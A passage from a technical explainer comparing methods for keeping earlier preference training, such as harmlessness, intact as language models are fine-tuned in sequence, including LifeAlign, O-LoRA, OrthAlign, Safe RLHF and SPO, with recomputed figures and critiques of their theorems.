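LifeAlign forgot nothing on average and finished close to joint training. Simple experience replay (ER) had the next highest final score. GEM, which uses stored examples to constrain updates, did much worse than ER. *A continual learning survey* (2019) suggests, however, that such constraints could avoid the overfitting to stored examples that replay can cause.

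Three of these averages disagree with the scores that Li and colleagues report for the individual sets. Joint training's six BLEU-4 scores average 29.03, not the printed 30.64, which lowers its final score to 37.46 and puts LifeAlign slightly ahead. The judge's scores for plain sequential training average 44.52, not 39.72, so O-LoRA beat sequential training by about 4 points, less than half the gap in the table. O-LoRA's ROUGE-L score should be 16.83, not the 6.83 in the main table, so L2P had the lowest ROUGE-L score rather than O-LoRA.

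Averages also hide large differences between the datasets. By the judge's scores, EWC stayed more harmless than LifeAlign on HH-RLHF (61.8 against 54.4) but did far worse on Safe-RLHF (41.6 against 64.7). LifeAlign's helpfulness score ended at 46.5, compared with 54.0 for joint training and 55.1 for a model trained on helpfulness alone.

Some of LifeAlign's lead does not come from forgetting less. TruthfulQA was the last set in training, so no later training could cause forgetting, yet LifeAlign scored 11.5 points more than ER on it, averaged over the three measures. This set accounts for about a third of LifeAlign's lead over ER in the final score.

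### Which part does the work?

Li and colleagues removed the focalized loss and the consolidation step in turn. Without either, the method is essentially simple replay, and its final judge score is the same as ER's.

| Version | Backward transfer | Final score | Backward transfer, judge | Final score, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.98 | 31.63 | −7.02 | 49.11 |
| Focalized loss only | −2.49 | 34.50 | −4.47 | 51.83 |
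| Consolidation only | −0.41 | 36.21 | −0.01 | 55.63 |
| Both | +0.91 | 37.66 | +1.31 | 57.42 |

Consolidation is clearly the more effective of the two additions. Added to replay by itself, it removes nearly all the remaining forgetting, and it raises the final score by 4.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the focalized loss. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of trimming and shrinking, or test consolidation without a buffer.

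How much replay reduces forgetting depends on the measure. Compared with plain sequential training, ER reduced forgetting by 96% on ROUGE-L and 67% on BLEU-4, but by only 28% on the judge's scores. This may be because stored answers restore the expected wording and format more easily than the qualities the judge assesses. The two overlap scores make up two thirds of the average, so the average makes replay look more protective than the judge's scores do.

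The supervised stage may have caused much of the forgetting, because its learning rate was 20 times that of the preference stage and both stages made the same number of passes through the data. COPR's results are consistent with a larger role for replaying rankings, but those experiments used different tasks and measures.

### Other orders, other models

LifeAlign showed little forgetting when the order of the six sets changed. With the order reversed, its backward transfer on the judge's scores was +0.51, compared with −3.41 for ER and −5.64 for CPPO. In a third, random order, it was again positive or close to zero.

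On other models, LifeAlign's advantage over simple replay was much smaller. The table gives averages over the three measures.

| Model | ER, backward transfer | LifeAlign, backward transfer | ER, final score | LifeAlign, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | −4.46 | +0.91 | 32.22 | 37.67 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −2.35 | −0.36 | 38.71 | 40.10 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.64 | +1.86 | 38.06 | 39.91 |

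On Mistral, LifeAlign did forget by some measures, with backward transfer of −1.10 on ROUGE-L and −1.74 on the judge's scores, though it was +1.76 on BLEU-4. Its final judge score beat ER's by only 0.7 points, compared with 8.3 on Qwen. The LifeAlign paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so the 0.7-point gap could be chance.

The comparison also favours LifeAlign in two ways. Li and colleagues chose LifeAlign's two consolidation settings based on results, while the other methods used settings from earlier papers or common practice. They also adapted every method to the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but CPPO was built for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, so its result of −8.40 is weak evidence about CPPO in its original form.

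No independent group appears to have rerun the comparison. Bhandari and colleagues cite LifeAlign as earlier evidence of forgetting, and Chen and colleagues classify it in their survey as a form of alignment memory, but neither group tested it.

### Replay can overshoot

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) provide the closest independent evidence in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, although they replayed worked examples instead of comparisons. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B successively on programming, German summaries and science questions. At every stage, they mixed 5,000 new examples with the same 500 stored ones, of which 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer.

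They replayed these examples in two ways. One trained the model on the stored answers, and the other trained it to match the original model's outputs on the same text, before those outputs are converted to probabilities. The table shows the percentages of harmful requests answered and of harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
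|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Replay of stored answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Replay of the original model's outputs | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Both kinds of replay | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Replaying the stored answers made both models much more cautious than they were at the start. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusals rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Matching the original outputs kept both models closer to their starting behaviour, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. A developer who looked only at the three new tasks would have missed this difference, because scores on them were similar under every method.

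The mix of requests in the replay buffer also mattered. When the buffer held equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate on the harder harmless requests was 11 to 15 percentage points lower in the two orders tested, but the rate at which it answered harmful requests was 1 to 6 points higher.

DPO on stored comparisons probably behaves more like training on stored answers, since it keeps widening the margin between the preferred and rejected answers after the model has recovered the old preference. If the hospital replays only comparisons that favour refusals, its model may start refusing ordinary questions about doses, so the buffer should also include comparisons that favour helpful answers.

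### When the old comparisons are gone

A developer who never had the earlier data, or has to delete it, can't use a buffer. Li and colleagues suggest a version without stored examples as future work, to protect privacy. The usual alternative is to have the model generate substitute examples before the new training begins.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, did this without a prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker and let it write, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text while it learned a hardware design language. This removed nearly all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. In other experiments, very small models trained on huge amounts of text could not learn a new language without losing some of the old one, even with replay, because they had too little spare capacity.

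The generated texts resembled articles, stories and code. They may include few dangerous requests and refusals, so they may not protect a particular preference. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) instead prompted models to write safety-related requests and answer them. They filtered out poor or repeated requests, used a safety classifier to find harmful answers, and revised those answers. While the model learned a single new task, one in ten of its training examples came from this collection.

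One of the four models, OLMo2, has public training data, so the generated data could be compared directly with the original. On average over five tasks, 0.95% of the model's answers to safety test prompts were harmful with no replay, 0.60% with replay of its original safety data and 0.50% with replay of the generated data. Because the rate is so low even without replay, this test can show only small improvements from any method.

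Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers was 6.28% without replay, 5.91% when it replayed its own unedited answers, and 0.58% when the harmful ones were revised first. Nearly all the improvement came from correcting the old model's answers, so preserving its behaviour could not have achieved it. Replaying more did not help on one safety test after mathematics training, where Llama's rate rose from 0.86% to 8.07% when the share of generated answers went from 10% to 30%. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not refusals of harmless requests, the side effect that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found.

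Generating a comparison is harder, because something has to rank the answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes a DPO stage meant to restore abilities that earlier training had weakened, including safety. Several open models answer each prompt. A judge model from a different family then compares the answers in pairs and ranks them by number of wins. A hospital could build a set of comparisons this way without any of the old ones, but its model would learn the judge's preferences, which may differ from those of the people who labelled the original data.

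A policy trained with DPO can also rank answers by its implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) samples answers from the current policy and treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This reward only approximates human judgement, so the method still mixes in comparisons from an existing preference dataset to limit forgetting. Computing the reward also requires the reference model, and a hospital that downloaded only the finished policy might not have it.

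Generated examples may not protect privacy either, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. GR-SAP builds on earlier work that used this tendency to extract alignment data from open models. A developer who must delete people's comparisons would have to check that the generated examples don't contain them.

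## Can updates for different preferences be kept apart in the weights?

A developer who has deleted the old comparisons may still have the adapter trained on them. The adapter's weights show the directions in which the earlier training changed the model, so the developer can try to keep later updates out of those directions.

In the earlier example with two weights, training on A moved the weights by $(2,0)$, along the direction $u = (1,0)$. To protect that direction, the developer multiplies every later update by the projection matrix

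$$P = I - uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which deletes the part of the update along $u$ and keeps the rest. B's step becomes $(0,2)$, as it did under the projection used for *HPSv3++*, but this version needs only the saved update and none of A's comparisons. To protect several perpendicular directions, the developer puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$ and uses $P = I - UU^\top$.

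### O-LoRA's separate adapters

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, applied this idea to ordinary text tasks. Their method, O-LoRA, trains a new adapter $B_tA_t$ for each task and freezes the earlier ones, which stay active. The columns of $B_t$ are the directions in which the adapter can change a layer's output. O-LoRA adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

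$$L_t + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert B_i^\top B_t \rVert^2.$$

The penalty adds up the squared inner products between old and new columns, so it is zero only when every new column is at right angles to every old one. The table shows final accuracy for T5-Large on task sequences of two lengths, averaged over three task orders for each length.

| Training | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for the whole sequence | 43.7% | 1.6% |
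| A new adapter per task, earlier ones frozen | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Joint training | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing the old adapters. The penalty added another 8 to 9 points, which suggests that adapters trained without it overlap enough to hurt performance. But these tasks have fixed correct labels. On the preference datasets in LifeAlign's comparison, O-LoRA still lost 18 points by the judge's scores.

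### How OrthAlign chooses its directions

*OrthAlign*, first circulated in September 2025, applies projection to preferences. It starts with a rank-16 adapter trained on the first preference, such as harmlessness.

OrthAlign first applies singular value decomposition to the adapter's update. This splits the update into patterns that each pair an input direction with an output direction, and at most 16 of them have a strength above zero. OrthAlign treats these as critical to harmlessness and searches the rest for patterns that later updates can use.

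The second step decides how many unused directions the next preference may have. A direction that the first stage ignored could still affect harmlessness once later training starts to use it. OrthAlign therefore gives $k$ unused patterns the average strength of the leading ones and measures the effect on a reward, computed from examples of the first preference:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

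$R$ is the average gain in the preferred answer's log-probability over the reference model, with any fall counted as zero. A binary search finds the largest $k$ that keeps the change in $R$ within a chosen tolerance.

In the third step, OrthAlign puts the $k$ chosen output directions in a matrix $\hat U$ and replaces each new gradient $G$ with $\hat U \hat U^\top G$, which keeps only the part of the gradient in those directions. Finally, it limits the update's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. OrthAlign repeats this procedure for the next preference.

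The researchers' own check shows that activating the unused directions substantially lowers $R$. On 3,000 training examples, $R$ fell from 3.72 for the original adapter to 2.50 with 12 more directions active and 1.83 with 26. They recommend a tolerance of "no less than 2/3 of the original rewards". If this means that $R$ should keep at least two-thirds of its value, activating 12 extra directions meets the tolerance but activating 13 does not. When they trained with different numbers of directions, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 to 81.3% with 26.

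The reward also leaves out rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3, $R$ is 1, although the preferred answer's margin over the rejected one is now 2 lower than under the reference. Since all the unused patterns have a strength of zero, the decomposition doesn't rank them. The tolerance mainly controls how many directions are available for the next preference.

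### Three preferences in sequence

The main experiment trained supervised versions of Llama-3 and Mistral-7B on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, in that order. The harmlessness data consisted of 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, and the data for the other two preferences came from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

The table covers the UltraFeedback runs. "Harmless" is how often Llama Guard classified answers to dangerous requests as harmless, "helpful" is a win rate from a language-model judge, and "truthful" is a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA. MODPO adds the other preferences' rewards to DPO's margin, and SPO does so one preference at a time. RS-DPO trains on the sampled answers with the largest gap in reward. Soups, TSV-M and KnOTS merge separately trained models.

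| Method | Llama: harmless | Helpful | Truthful | Mistral: harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| MODPO | 56.5 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 60.0 |
| SPO | 58.4 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 75.5 | 61.6 |
| Soups | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 34.2 | 71.9 | 61.1 |
| RS-DPO | 80.6 | 71.9 | 63.9 | 71.9 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
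| TSV-M | 68.7 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| KnOTS | 82.3 | 63.7 | 61.8 | 64.5 | 72.8 | 59.2 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |

OrthAlign's advantage is mostly in harmlessness, the first preference trained. Plain DPO was slightly better on truthfulness, the last preference, on both models, as one would expect if nothing constrained the updates in that stage.

The abstract claims maximum gains of "34.61% to 50.89%" on a single preference. These match the percentage-point differences in harmlessness between OrthAlign and DPO in this table. As relative increases, they would be 66% and 188%. The abstract also claims an average overall improvement of 13.96%, close to OrthAlign's average lead over DPO of 13.8 points across both models and both data sources. OrthAlign's lead in average score over the best competing method in each case was between 3.0 and 5.8 points.

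Final scores alone don't show how much a model forgot. An additional test of training order, on Llama with UltraFeedback, shows this better because it includes models trained on only one preference.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on harmlessness only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 38.5 | 77.2 |
| OrthAlign: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| OrthAlign: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7 | 61.9 |

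If OrthAlign's first stage matched the corresponding single-preference run, harmlessness lost only 2.3 points when learned first, but helpfulness lost 15.4. The researchers conclude that their method is robust to training order because the averages are similar, at 79.6 and 77.3. They overlook the large drop in helpfulness, which is the kind of loss the method is meant to prevent.

The projection also works when added to other training methods. The next table shows Llama's results on harmlessness and helpfulness, with HelpSteer2 as the source for helpfulness.

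| Method | Harmless: alone | With projection | Helpful: alone | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 93.8 | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| MODPO | 48.5 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| SPO | 71.2 | 92.9 | 61.2 | 67.3 |

(The paper prints gains in helpfulness of 2.32 for MODPO and 0.04 for SPO, but its own scores give 3.07 and 6.04.)

Helpfulness rose in all three cases, so the smaller, more confined updates may also be reducing overfitting. If they only protected harmlessness, they would more likely slow the learning of helpfulness.

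### What the theorems guarantee

OrthAlign's first theorem concerns a safety score $g$, where higher is better. Let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the score curves as the weights change. If an update $\Delta\theta$ avoids the $k$ directions with the strongest curvature, the theorem states that

$$g(\theta + \Delta\theta) - g(\theta) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{k+1}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

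where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the next-strongest curvature. But this is a limit on how much safety can improve. Protection requires a limit on how far it can fall, and a fall of any size satisfies the inequality.

The proof also assumes that no curvature is negative and leaves out the first-order term. Under those assumptions, no update could lower the score. That would be true of a model whose safety is at a minimum, which is the opposite of a model that has just learned to be safe.

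The bound protects safety if $g$ is a safety loss, where lower is better. Training has brought the loss to a minimum, so it curves upwards in every direction, and avoiding the steepest directions limits how much an update can raise it. If the strongest curvature is 10 and the strongest remaining after those directions are excluded is 0.1, an update of length 1 could raise the loss by up to 5 if unrestricted, but by at most 0.05 if it avoids them. The bound also works if $g$ is a score at its maximum and the $\lambda$ values measure how steeply it curves downwards.

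Even the corrected bound doesn't fit OrthAlign well. The theorem is about updates that avoid directions in which the safety score curves strongly, but OrthAlign avoids the directions in which the first adapter moved, which aren't necessarily the same. DPO also rarely reaches a true minimum, because its loss keeps falling as margins grow, so the first-order term may not be zero.

A second part of the theorem adds up the per-step bound over many steps, but each later step starts where the previous one ended. If the curvature is constant, 100 equal steps in one direction do 100 times as much damage as that sum allows.

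The second theorem shows that if $T$ updates each have a spectral norm of at most $\tau$, the norm of a weight matrix $W$ grows by no more than $T\tau$. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 calls this guarantee "linear Lipschitz growth". It limits how strongly a layer can magnify differences in its input. The bound follows from the size limit alone, so it holds even if the updates aren't perpendicular. It doesn't protect a preference, because reversing the sign of every number in $W$ reverses the sign of all its outputs without changing its norm. The growth is linear only within one layer. If the norm of each of 32 layers rises by 1%, the corresponding bound for the whole stack rises by 37%.

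### Why right angles do not fix the answers

A single direction may not represent a whole preference set, even in a linear model. Suppose preference set A contains two comparisons, with differences of $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and training leaves the weights at $(2,1)$. The margins are 2 and 3. An update of $(-3,6)$ is at right angles to $(2,1)$, but it changes the margins to −1 and 6, so the model now gets the first comparison wrong.

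In a network with several layers, the effect of one weight depends on others. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers scores an input $x$ as $w_2 w_1 x$. Both weights start at 1. The first training stage moves $w_1$ to 3, and the second moves $w_2$ to −1. The two updates, $(2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$, are perpendicular, but the second still changes the score for $x = 1$ from 3 to −3.

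O-LoRA's printed formula and OrthAlign's projection have a further limitation, because they restrict a layer's output directions but not the inputs to which the update responds. Suppose an old prompt sends $(1,0)$ into a layer, and the first adapter responds with $(1,0)$. Compare two possible later updates:

$$\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

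$\Delta_1$ avoids the old output direction, as the projection requires, but it changes the adapters' combined output for the old prompt to $(1,3)$. The projection would remove $\Delta_2$ because it uses the old output direction, even though $\Delta_2$ outputs zero for the old prompt and so doesn't change the old answer.

*OPLoRA* projects updates on both the input and output sides, which exactly preserves the strongest patterns in a frozen weight matrix. But a pattern's strength doesn't show whether a particular preference depends on it.

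### Forgetting between nearly perpendicular updates

Bhandari and colleagues found that unprotected updates were already close to perpendicular to what the adapter had learned, but the earlier preference still weakened in five of eight runs. Random starting numbers dominated their angle measurement, but even so, it is unclear what a method that enforces right angles can add.

Part of the answer is that O-LoRA imposes many more conditions. Bhandari and colleagues computed a single angle for the whole adapter, so an overlap in one layer can cancel an opposite overlap in another. With rank 16, O-LoRA's penalty pushes 256 separate inner products towards zero for each pair of old and new matrices.

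OrthAlign also restricts the update far more than removing the overlap would. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, deleting 16 directions from a random gradient would leave 99.8% of its length, while keeping only 12 directions would leave about 5%. Real gradients aren't random, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that OrthAlign may preserve harmlessness largely by allowing little change. Training with the same size limit and 12 randomly chosen directions, including some that the first adapter used, would test this. If harmlessness survived equally well, keeping the updates at right angles would not be the reason. The 2025 experiments varied the number of directions but did not include this comparison.

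### Choosing directions by their effect

A developer can instead look for directions that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, choose them from the inputs that each layer receives on old prompts. If the columns of $X$ are those inputs, an update with

$$\Delta W\, X = 0$$

doesn't change the layer's outputs on them. If every updated layer satisfies this condition, the first layer passes the same values to the second, the second passes the same values to the third, and so on. The final answer stays the same, however nonlinear the network is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for a competing method, AsFT.

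Exact protection covers only the stored prompts, and it uses up directions quickly. Each token has its own input vector, so 20 prompt-answer pairs of 200 tokens each could occupy 4,000 of a layer's 4,096 input directions. In practice, a developer would protect only the directions those inputs use most and accept small changes in the rest. The hospital would also need suitable prompts, but not the old rankings.

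Two other methods apply the same idea in the opposite order, protecting general abilities while a model learns safety. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) project the gradients of reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They report strong safety results using 40% of the human-labelled data in PKU-SafeRLHF, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or instruction-following. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes gradients on a small set of general examples and removes their main directions from each safety gradient. This method measures behaviour more directly than an adapter's old path does, but it protects only against the first-order effect of each step.

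### Running out of directions

If each preference reserved 16 output directions, a layer with 4,096 outputs would have none left after 256 preferences. Some preferences may need fewer than 16. With a smaller T5 model, Wang and colleagues found that O-LoRA's average accuracy was 73.0% at rank 2 and 74.2% at rank 16. But they tested at most 15 tasks, and they write that sequences of hundreds need further study.

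OrthAlign's tolerance would probably become a problem much sooner. If each new preference were allowed to remove a third of the first one's remaining reward, that reward could fall to 13% of its original value after five more preferences. *OrthAlign*'s experiments stop at three preferences.

Learning also becomes harder when a new preference depends mostly on protected directions. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) analyses a related trade-off, assuming that models represent safety and capabilities linearly. It measures the trade-off by the squared projection of the safety direction onto the directions used by capabilities, so the trade-off is greatest when the safety direction lies entirely within their span.

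The two-weight example shows a similar drawback for updates to the weights. Suppose the people who labelled B preferred answers that were three units less detailed and one unit more cautious, so $d_B = (-3,1)$. Starting from $(2,0)$, unprotected training can give B a margin of 2 by moving the weights only about 2.5 units. If the weight on detail can't change, the weight on caution has to rise by 8.

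Strict protection can even block changes that would help. With the original A and B, the weights $(2,2)$ give both sets a margin of 2. Keeping both margins at exactly 2 fixes both weights, so the model can't learn anything else. Suppose a third set, C, has a difference of $(3,-4)$, which gives it a margin of −2. The weights $(6,4)$ would satisfy all three sets, raising A's margin to 6 and leaving B's at 2. Projection blocks this change because it alters A's margin, even though the margin increases. A rule that blocked only harmful changes would allow it, but the developer would need some of the old comparisons to tell which changes were harmful.

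## How can preferences be learned in an order of priority?

Projection protects whatever the model learned first, even if a later preference matters more. The hospital ranks harmlessness above clinical usefulness, so the model must not become more harmful in order to be more useful. A developer can turn such a ranking into a training rule in several ways, and which answer is best can depend on the rule.

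Suppose a nurse asks how to increase a patient's dose of a strong sedative, and the model could give one of three answers. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Harmlessness | Usefulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: says only to call the pharmacist | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B: gives the normal range and the warning signs | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| C: gives a full schedule, including doses above the usual maximum | 6 | 10 | 16 |

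A strict order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks answers by harmlessness and uses usefulness only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This gives A. A threshold rule accepts every answer that scores at least 8 for harmlessness and selects the most useful of those, which is B. A weighted trade-off adds the weighted scores, and with equal weights it gives C.

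If harmlessness is given a weight $w$ in the sum, B wins when $w$ is between 1.33 and 4, and A wins when $w$ is above 4. But no single weight makes the weighted sum match the threshold rule on every question. Suppose another question has only two possible answers. The first scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for usefulness, and the second scores 7 for harmlessness and 10 for usefulness. The threshold rule picks the first. The weighted sum picks it only if $w$ is above 4, but any such weight also makes it choose A for the sedative question.

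A strict order often gives too much weight to small differences in learned scores. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model and one answer leads by 0.01 in harmlessness, people would prefer the safer answer 50.2% of the time, yet under a strict order that lead outweighs any difference in usefulness. The threshold rule avoids this, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the rule doesn't determine which answer to pick when every answer falls below it.

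### Strict priority in reinforcement learning

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed algorithms for objectives ranked in a strict order of priority. They give Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of a task that is hard to express with a single reward, because some of its objectives always outrank others.

Their definition narrows down the set of all policies, $\Pi_0$, one objective at a time. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward on objective $i$, the policies that survive step $i$ are

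$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \Big\}.$$

If every tolerance $\epsilon_i$ is zero, the order is strict. In the sedative example, a tolerance of 1 on harmlessness, applied to single answers, would keep both A and B, and B would then be chosen because it is more useful. A tolerance sets how far a score may fall below the best attainable one, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance how safe a policy can be.

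One of their algorithms estimates the future reward of each action under each objective. It discards every action that falls more than $\tau$ below the best on the first objective, then does the same for the second objective with the remaining actions, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that it reaches a lexicographically optimal policy in small, finite problems, provided it keeps trying every action and $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. A developer usually can't know that gap beforehand. If $\tau$ is larger, small losses at each step can add up to a total loss of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on the first objective, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future rewards. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ allows a loss of up to 10.

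The other algorithm suits neural networks better. It improves objective $i$ while holding each higher objective $j$ near the level $k_j$ that it has already reached:

$$\max_\theta K_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_j(\theta) \ge k_j - \tau \ \text{ for all } j < i.$$

Here $K_j(\theta)$ measures performance on objective $j$. As in COPR, a Lagrange multiplier puts a price on breaking each limit:

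$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \eta\,(k_j - \tau - K_j(\theta))\big).$$

If harmlessness has reached 0.90 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the lower limit is 0.88. If harmlessness then falls to 0.80, each update at that level adds $0.08\eta$ to the penalty weight. The weight keeps rising until harmlessness returns to 0.88, no matter how much usefulness the policy would gain by ignoring the limit.

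Skalse and colleagues update all the objectives together, and make the learning rate for each lower-priority objective shrink relative to the rate for the one above it. They prove that, under suitable conditions, this reaches the same kind of solution as optimising one objective after another. The limits and the learning rates set the ranking, so a developer can enforce a hierarchy without training in sequence.

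Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated tasks, each with a reward and a safety cost. On a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based version was the safest method but earned no reward. The policy-based versions were about as safe as two competing constrained methods and earned more reward. In a driving task with dense traffic, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic agents still increased their reward for reaching the destination. They describe this as failing gracefully. For the hospital it would be a serious failure, because a model that couldn't learn to be harmless would still become more useful. Checking for a minimum level of harmlessness before release would catch this.

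### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a threshold to a language model. Crowdworkers ranked the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% in other comparisons based on a single overall preference.

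The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. But comparisons determine only differences between scores, so they can't say where harm begins. The safety labels supply that point. With $s = +1$ for a harmful answer and $s = -1$ for a harmless one, the cost model's loss includes the extra term

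$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot C(x,y)\big),$$

which pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

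where a positive $d$ makes the limit stricter. An average leaves room for rare but serious harm. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, and the policy passes with $d = 0$.

A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost during training. It rises when the average cost is too high and falls when the cost is low enough. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. Each round used new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts written to draw out harmful answers. The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45% on the researchers' own test prompts, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose.

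Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, though, for any limit on an *average* cost, some fixed weight leads to the same ideal policy. The multiplier's practical advantage is that it searches for this weight and keeps adjusting it as the policy changes.

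The limit is only as reliable as the cost model, which classified about 85% of test answers correctly in the second and third rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee about how likely the finished model is to satisfy the constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) narrows this gap by proving convergence for two related algorithms that don't need a fitted reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and requires every policy run during training to meet the harmlessness constraints, including those run only to collect feedback.

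### From thresholds to a two-stage loss

Safe RLHF trains on both preferences at once. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; final version at AAAI 2025) presents a method, SPO, that trains on them in order and needs no separate reward models.

The first stage is ordinary DPO, which turns the starting policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second stage looks for the policy $\pi_2$ that solves

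$$\max_{\pi_2}\ \mathbb{E}[R_2] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_1] \ge H_1, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1) \le H_0.$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards for the earlier and newer preferences, $H_1$ is the lowest acceptable earlier reward, and $H_0$ limits how far the policy may move. With a multiplier $\alpha$ for the first limit and $\beta$ for the second, the policy has to maximise

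$$\mathbb{E}[R_2 + \alpha R_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1),$$

apart from constants. This is the RLHF objective with $R_2 + \alpha R_1$ as the reward and $\pi_1$ as the reference, so its solution has the form that DPO uses:

$$\pi_2^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R_2(x,y) + \alpha R_1(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Solving for the new reward gives

$$R_2 = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} - \alpha R_1 + \beta \log Z_2(x).$$

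The first stage supplies $R_1 = \beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z_1(x)$. Both sums $Z$ cancel when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. If $\phi_i$ is the amount by which stage $i$ raised the log-probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, the second-stage loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1)\big].$$

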